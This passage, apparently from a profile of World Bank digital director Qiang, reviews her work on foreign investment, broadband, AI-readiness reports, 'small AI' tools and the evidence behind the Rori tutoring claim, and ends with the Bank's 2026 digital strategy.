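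The World Bank estimated that foreign investment brought more than 350,000 people into formal manufacturing jobs in Vietnam between 2007 and 2016, and that higher wages lifted at least 24,000 people out of poverty. These estimates are based on comparing workers in regions and industries with many foreign firms to workers in those with few, so they could overstate the national gain if some jobs moved from one place to another. Export figures also overstate the value Vietnam kept, because its exports relied on imported inputs.

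The book also covers investment by companies from developing countries, which had become much more common. In 2020, 158 of the Fortune Global 500, a list of the world's largest companies by revenue, came from developing countries, up from 76 in 2010, according to *An Investment Perspective on Global Value Chains*. One chapter is about companies in ICT, Qiang's old field, from South Korea, India and China. Their governments encouraged them to invest abroad. Many invested in rich countries to acquire technology, brands and customers, and set up production in poorer ones.

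In all three countries, ICT exports rose along with this investment. Qiang and her co-authors believe that going abroad helped the companies improve their technology. But usually only the most competitive companies invest abroad, and they would probably have exported more anyway. A government with weaker companies could spend a lot on the same policy and get much less from it.

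## What has she done and said as a director for digital development?

As a director, Qiang ran a department that helped governments bring more people online. Much of this work concerned regulation rather than financing. A lack of finance is seldom the main obstacle to building networks, according to the World Bank's *Digital infrastructure*. Private operators avoid poor and sparsely populated areas because they expect too little revenue there, and weak regulation and limited competition slow them down further. Her team therefore advised regulators as well as designing projects for the Bank to finance. Her biographies don't mention specific projects in cybersecurity or data protection.

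By October 2026 the World Bank Group had a record $6 billion in digital lending, according to the World Bank's *@ A Billion* (2026). The money went to more than 60 projects in more than 100 countries, so the average project received less than $100 million and some covered several countries. This total dates from a year after Qiang's last confirmed post, so it is only a rough guide to what she managed.

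The best-documented results come from before she became director. Between 2007 and 2022, seven regional projects in 38 countries gave 112 million people new or better broadband, according to a speech the World Bank published as *Sustainable development of digital economy* (2024). The projects combined new connections with laws to promote competition. The speaker, whom the Bank does not name, also said that a 10 percent increase in broadband penetration can raise GDP by 0.25 percent, a much smaller gain than governments had inferred from Qiang's 2009 study.

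### The 2023 report and the Barcelona interview

The *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2023*, the first in a new flagship series, came out on 5 March 2024. Its main finding was that people in all countries took up digital technology faster during the pandemic, but the gap between rich and poor countries still grew. Only one in four people in low-income countries could use the internet, according to the World Bank's press release, *Accelerated by COVID and AI, Global Digital Landscape Remains Uneven* (2024).

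Qiang had discussed the same gap a week earlier at MWC Barcelona, the mobile industry's trade show, whose schedule lists her interview for 27 February. She warned that 2.6 billion people were unconnected, according to Mobile World Live's *World Bank warns of growing digital divide* (2024), and blamed much of this on the price of handsets and data. She said expensive handsets also widened the gap between men and women because the head of the household usually owns the phone. The Bank was working with mobile operators and financial institutions on loans and subsidies for mobile plans, and she wanted governments to remove policies that raised handset prices.

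One of her figures was either wrong or misreported. Mobile World Live quotes her as saying that 850 million people did not have "any kind of digital ID". In the World Bank speech, 850 million is the number of people with no official identification, while 3.3 billion live in countries without digital ID for online services.

Later data support her emphasis on cost. In October 2026 the World Bank counted 2.2 billion people offline, but 228 million without broadband coverage. About nine in ten of the people offline therefore live within reach of a network, and the Bank says they are offline mainly because they cannot afford data or a device.

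### The 2025 report on AI

The second edition is the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025: Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025). Yan Liu, Qiang's co-author on the book about global value chains, led the team under Qiang's guidance. Liu and Qiang wrote the overview, but Qiang wrote none of the six chapters.

Qiang and Liu argue in the overview that a country needs "four Cs" to use AI:

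- Connectivity is broadband, along with the electricity and devices that people need to use it.
- Compute is processing power, meaning the chips, servers and data centres that run AI. A country can own these or rent them through cloud services.
- Context is data, AI models and applications that suit local languages and conditions.
- Competency is digital skills, from basic computer use to AI research.

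The table shows some of the report's figures for the Bank's four income groups. Co-location data centres rent space to other companies.

| Measure | High income | Upper-middle income | Lower-middle income | Low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People using the internet, 2024 | 93% | 81% | 54% | 27% |
| People covered by a 5G mobile network, 2024 | 84% | 65% | 35% | 4% |
| Data traffic per person, 2023 | 1,400 GB | 400 GB | 100 GB | 5 GB |
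| Share of the world's co-location data centre capacity, June 2025 | 77% | 18% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| People with basic digital skills, 2023 | 66% | 38% | 21% | Under 5% |
| Internet users who used ChatGPT, April 2025 | 24% | 5.8% | 4.7% | 0.7% |

The main problem is language. More than half of open-source AI training datasets are in English, and in 2024, 85 percent of start-ups that supply training data were in high-income countries.

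High-income countries have 17 percent of the world's population and about 16 times as much data centre capacity per person as the rest of the world. But they also produce 64 percent of global GDP. Relative to GDP, they have less than twice as much capacity, so most of the gap in data centres reflects the gap in income. High-income countries had also produced 87 percent of notable AI models by July 2025, but China, which is not a high-income country, had produced nearly all the others.

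### How the report ranks investments

Qiang and Liu advise governments to choose investments according to their country's AI readiness. Their report measures readiness with an index from the news company Tortoise Media. The index covers a country's total AI capacity and its capacity per person. The United States and China lead in total capacity, Singapore and Israel do well per person, and Ethiopia scores poorly on both. The table below summarizes the report's list of priorities.

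| | Low readiness | Medium readiness | High readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Adopt AI | Adopt and adapt AI | Adopt, adapt and invent |
| Connectivity | Electricity for everyone; better and cheaper broadband; access to devices | Faster broadband; internet exchange points; digital exports | Faster broadband; a stronger local digital industry |
| Compute | Mostly foreign data centres and cloud services | Domestic data centres, or regional ones for small countries | Advanced chips; AI data centres |
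| Context | Translation and existing models; better official statistics | Customised open-source models; local data in selected fields | Local data in all major fields; advanced domestic models |
| Competency | Digital literacy; basic and intermediate skills | Intermediate and advanced skills | Advanced AI skills; support for top researchers |

In the final chapter, Liu answers the objection that poor countries have more urgent needs, such as health care. She argues that waiting could deprive them of their best route out of poverty. Many countries grew richer by exporting, and AI threatens jobs in factories and in services sold online. A country that isn't yet rich might then lose its chance to create well-paid office jobs, which she calls "premature deprofessionalization".

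She also describes investment in the four Cs as "largely no-regret", because a country needs them for other digital technologies even if AI disappoints. This is convincing for electricity, broadband and basic skills, but less so for chips and data centres, which are expensive and soon out of date. Liu herself warns that governments may invest too early or in the wrong things. Renting computing power limits this risk for the least prepared countries. But the ranking includes no costs or expected returns, so a finance minister could not use it to choose between a data centre and a training programme for teachers.

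The final chapter also covers the dangers of AI, including misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its makers did not intend, and the use of AI to develop weapons or attack computer systems. Liu advises governments to focus on practical capacity, such as procedures for reporting incidents, and to follow existing international standards. She does not think writing AI safety laws from scratch is necessarily the priority.

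### "Every single job will be reshaped"

Qiang made some of the same points in her interview with Tony Maciulis of GZERO Media, presented in partnership with Microsoft. The interview probably took place at the 2025 annual meetings of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. Maciulis interviewed her colleague Axel van Trotsenburg there for the same series, according to GZERO Media's *Axel van Trotsenburg reflects on his 37-year career at the World Bank* (2025).

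She said that "every single job will be reshaped" by AI, and that demand for AI skills was growing faster in developing countries than in rich ones. The 2025 report supports the second statement. From 2021 to 2024, vacancies that required AI skills grew by 16 percent in upper-middle-income countries, 11 percent in lower-middle-income countries and 2 percent in high-income countries. But most of these jobs are still in rich countries. According to a World Bank factsheet on the report, only about one in five vacancies for generative AI skills was in a middle-income country.

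Her forecast about jobs is bolder than the report. Liu and Sharada Srinivasan, who wrote the first chapter, call AI's future effects highly uncertain and note that even in advanced economies, only 8 percent of firms had deliberately adopted AI.

### The case for small AI

Qiang wrote *Small AI, big impact*, an undated article on one of the World Bank's blogs, with Sangbu Kim, the Bank's vice president for digital work. "Small AI" is the Bank's name for affordable AI tools that address a local problem and run on ordinary devices. Kim and Qiang contrast these tools with the large language models that attract most of the attention and need huge amounts of data and computing power.

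Their examples include Nuru, an app that lets Kenyan farmers photograph a diseased leaf and get a diagnosis without a constant internet connection. In India, health workers use handheld devices to screen people for tuberculosis. Kim and Qiang think such tools work best when they address narrow problems and use something that already exists, such as WhatsApp or a government's register of farmers. The main argument for small AI is that people can benefit now, without waiting for their country to build data centres. They concede that it "may have limits in scale".

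### Does the Rori study show an extra year of schooling?

In the article, Kim and Qiang write that Rori, an AI mathematics tutor that students in Ghana use through WhatsApp, costs about $5 per student per year and "produces learning gains equal to an extra year of schooling".

The claim comes from a trial that *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) describes as a preliminary evaluation. Hannah Horne-Robinson worked for Rising Academies, the school network that created Rori. The researchers randomly assigned five of the network's schools to use Rori and six to continue as normal. Students in the first group used it during study hall for two 30-minute sessions a week, in addition to their usual lessons. All the students took the same 35-question test in February and August 2023.

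Students with Rori improved by 5.13 points on average, and the others by 2.12. The difference of 3.01 points is an effect size of 0.36 standard deviations, which is large for an educational programme.

"An extra year" is a reasonable way to describe this number. The students without Rori gained 2.12 points in nearly seven months, so at their pace 3.01 points would take almost ten months, about a school year. Another method gives a larger figure. According to a World Bank blog post, researchers who compared adults' reading skills in five countries found that one standard deviation corresponded to 4.7 to 6.5 years of school. By that measure Rori added 1.7 to 2.3 years, although a scale for adult reading may not suit children's mathematics.

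The estimate itself is much less certain than it looks. Henkel and colleagues calculated its statistical significance as if they had assigned each student separately, but they assigned whole schools. Students at one school share teachers and tend to get similar results, so 477 students in 11 schools provide less information than 477 unrelated students. The standard correction multiplies the variance of the estimate by:

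1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of students per school, about 43, and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between schools. *AI, implementation and academic outcomes in poor resource settings* (Asiedu, Henkel and Horne-Robinson, 2024), the registration of a follow-up trial, gives ρ as 0.09 in the first study's baseline data. The variance is then 4.8 times as large, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the gain runs from about zero to six points. This calculation is rough because ρ may differ for improvements in scores, but the result is borderline rather than highly significant.

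Another problem is that 160 of the 637 students who took the first test did not take the second. The share missing was 30 percent in the schools with Rori and 20 percent in the others. Henkel and colleagues argue that this does not affect the result because they measured each student's improvement. But it could if students who often miss school also learn less from their lessons.

The trial also gave one group an extra hour of mathematics a week, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the AI and how much from the extra practice. It doesn't support Kim and Qiang's unqualified claim, which leaves out the researchers' warning to interpret the results cautiously.

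Larger trials should give a better answer. Asiedu, Henkel and Horne-Robinson planned a follow-up for 2025 with about 2,500 students in 17 schools, including five government schools, to test whether Rori would work without the first study's frequent monitoring visits. But they calculated that the trial could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.49 or more, which is larger than the original result. The next trial will have about 8,100 students in 45 schools, according to *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts*, a project page from J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials. J-PAL describes the 2025 pilot as proof that the approach is feasible, but does not report its effect on learning. The World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) nevertheless repeated the claim of an additional year, without naming Rori.

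### How small is small AI?

Rori is also an awkward example of small AI. The student's phone is simple, but the system depends on a data connection and paid access to a language model. Kim and Qiang write that its makers trained it on "just 500 micro-lessons", but in the study those lessons are the curriculum that students work through, not the data used to train the language model.

The $5 is the marginal cost of adding one more student and excludes the cost of developing the tutor. The strongest objection to small AI concerns these development costs. It comes from Adebayo Alonge, who builds small AI himself. His company makes a handheld sensor that pharmacists use to detect counterfeit medicines. In *What the Global South Teaches Silicon Valley About Deploying AI Responsibly*, Alonge (2026) supports the Bank's idea but argues that a tool that is cheap to use can still be expensive to make.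 His team found it harder to fit their model onto a phone than to run it in the cloud. Developers also have to collect data, build hardware and train users, and he complains that funders hear "small AI" and expect to pay $500,000.

Alonge has an interest in larger grants, and his own figures suggest that high development costs matter less when many people use a product. His company raised more than $11 million and reaches more than five million patients a month, which is about $2 of investment per monthly patient. But Kim and Qiang recommend small AI for "hyper-local" problems, where there may be few users to share the cost. Governments can reduce that cost by providing data that many developers can use, as Kim and Qiang suggest, and developers can adapt open-source models instead of starting from nothing.

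Small AI also does little to change who profits from AI. Liu writes in the 2025 report that most of the gains go to those who produce and own the technology, and that the more digitally advanced developing countries should therefore try to build some of their own.

### The 2026 digital strategy

The World Bank Group launched its first digital strategy in Seoul on 20 October 2026, as Paul (2026), in *World Bank launches first digital strategy to expand internet access*, reported. It has four priorities, according to Telecompaper's *World Bank Group launches first digital strategy*:

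- expanding broadband
- making devices and data more affordable
- building digital skills and the capacity to provide digital services
- preparing countries to use AI safely

The Bank wants to reach one billion people by 2030, 600 million of them with broadband and 400 million with digital services. It also plans to offer shared, pay-as-you-go computing power for AI, starting with countries in Africa and Latin America. This could lower one of the costs that Alonge describes.

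The Bank presents the strategy partly as a response to a shortage of jobs. About 1.2 billion young people in developing countries will reach working age over the next 10 to 15 years, but the Bank expects those economies to create only about 420 million jobs. The Bank's president, Ajay Banga, calls small AI "AI for the people" in IANS's *World Bank unveils first digital strategy* (2026).

Paul reports that 23 percent of people in low-income countries used the internet in 2025, lower than the 27 percent the 2025 report gives for 2024. The difference is more likely due to revised data or changes in the list of low-income countries than to so many people giving up the internet.

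The strategy has much in common with the reports Qiang oversaw, and the Bank was already working on it while she was a director. In his foreword to the 2025 report, Van Trotsenburg mentioned a new digital strategy with AI readiness as a "core pillar". But there is no evidence of what she contributed to the strategy. Her last public appearances with a known or likely date are from late 2025, including a place on the programme of the session *AI and Emerging Technologies Driving Green Growth* (2025). She has no known public statements from 2026 and no known seat on an outside board or commission.
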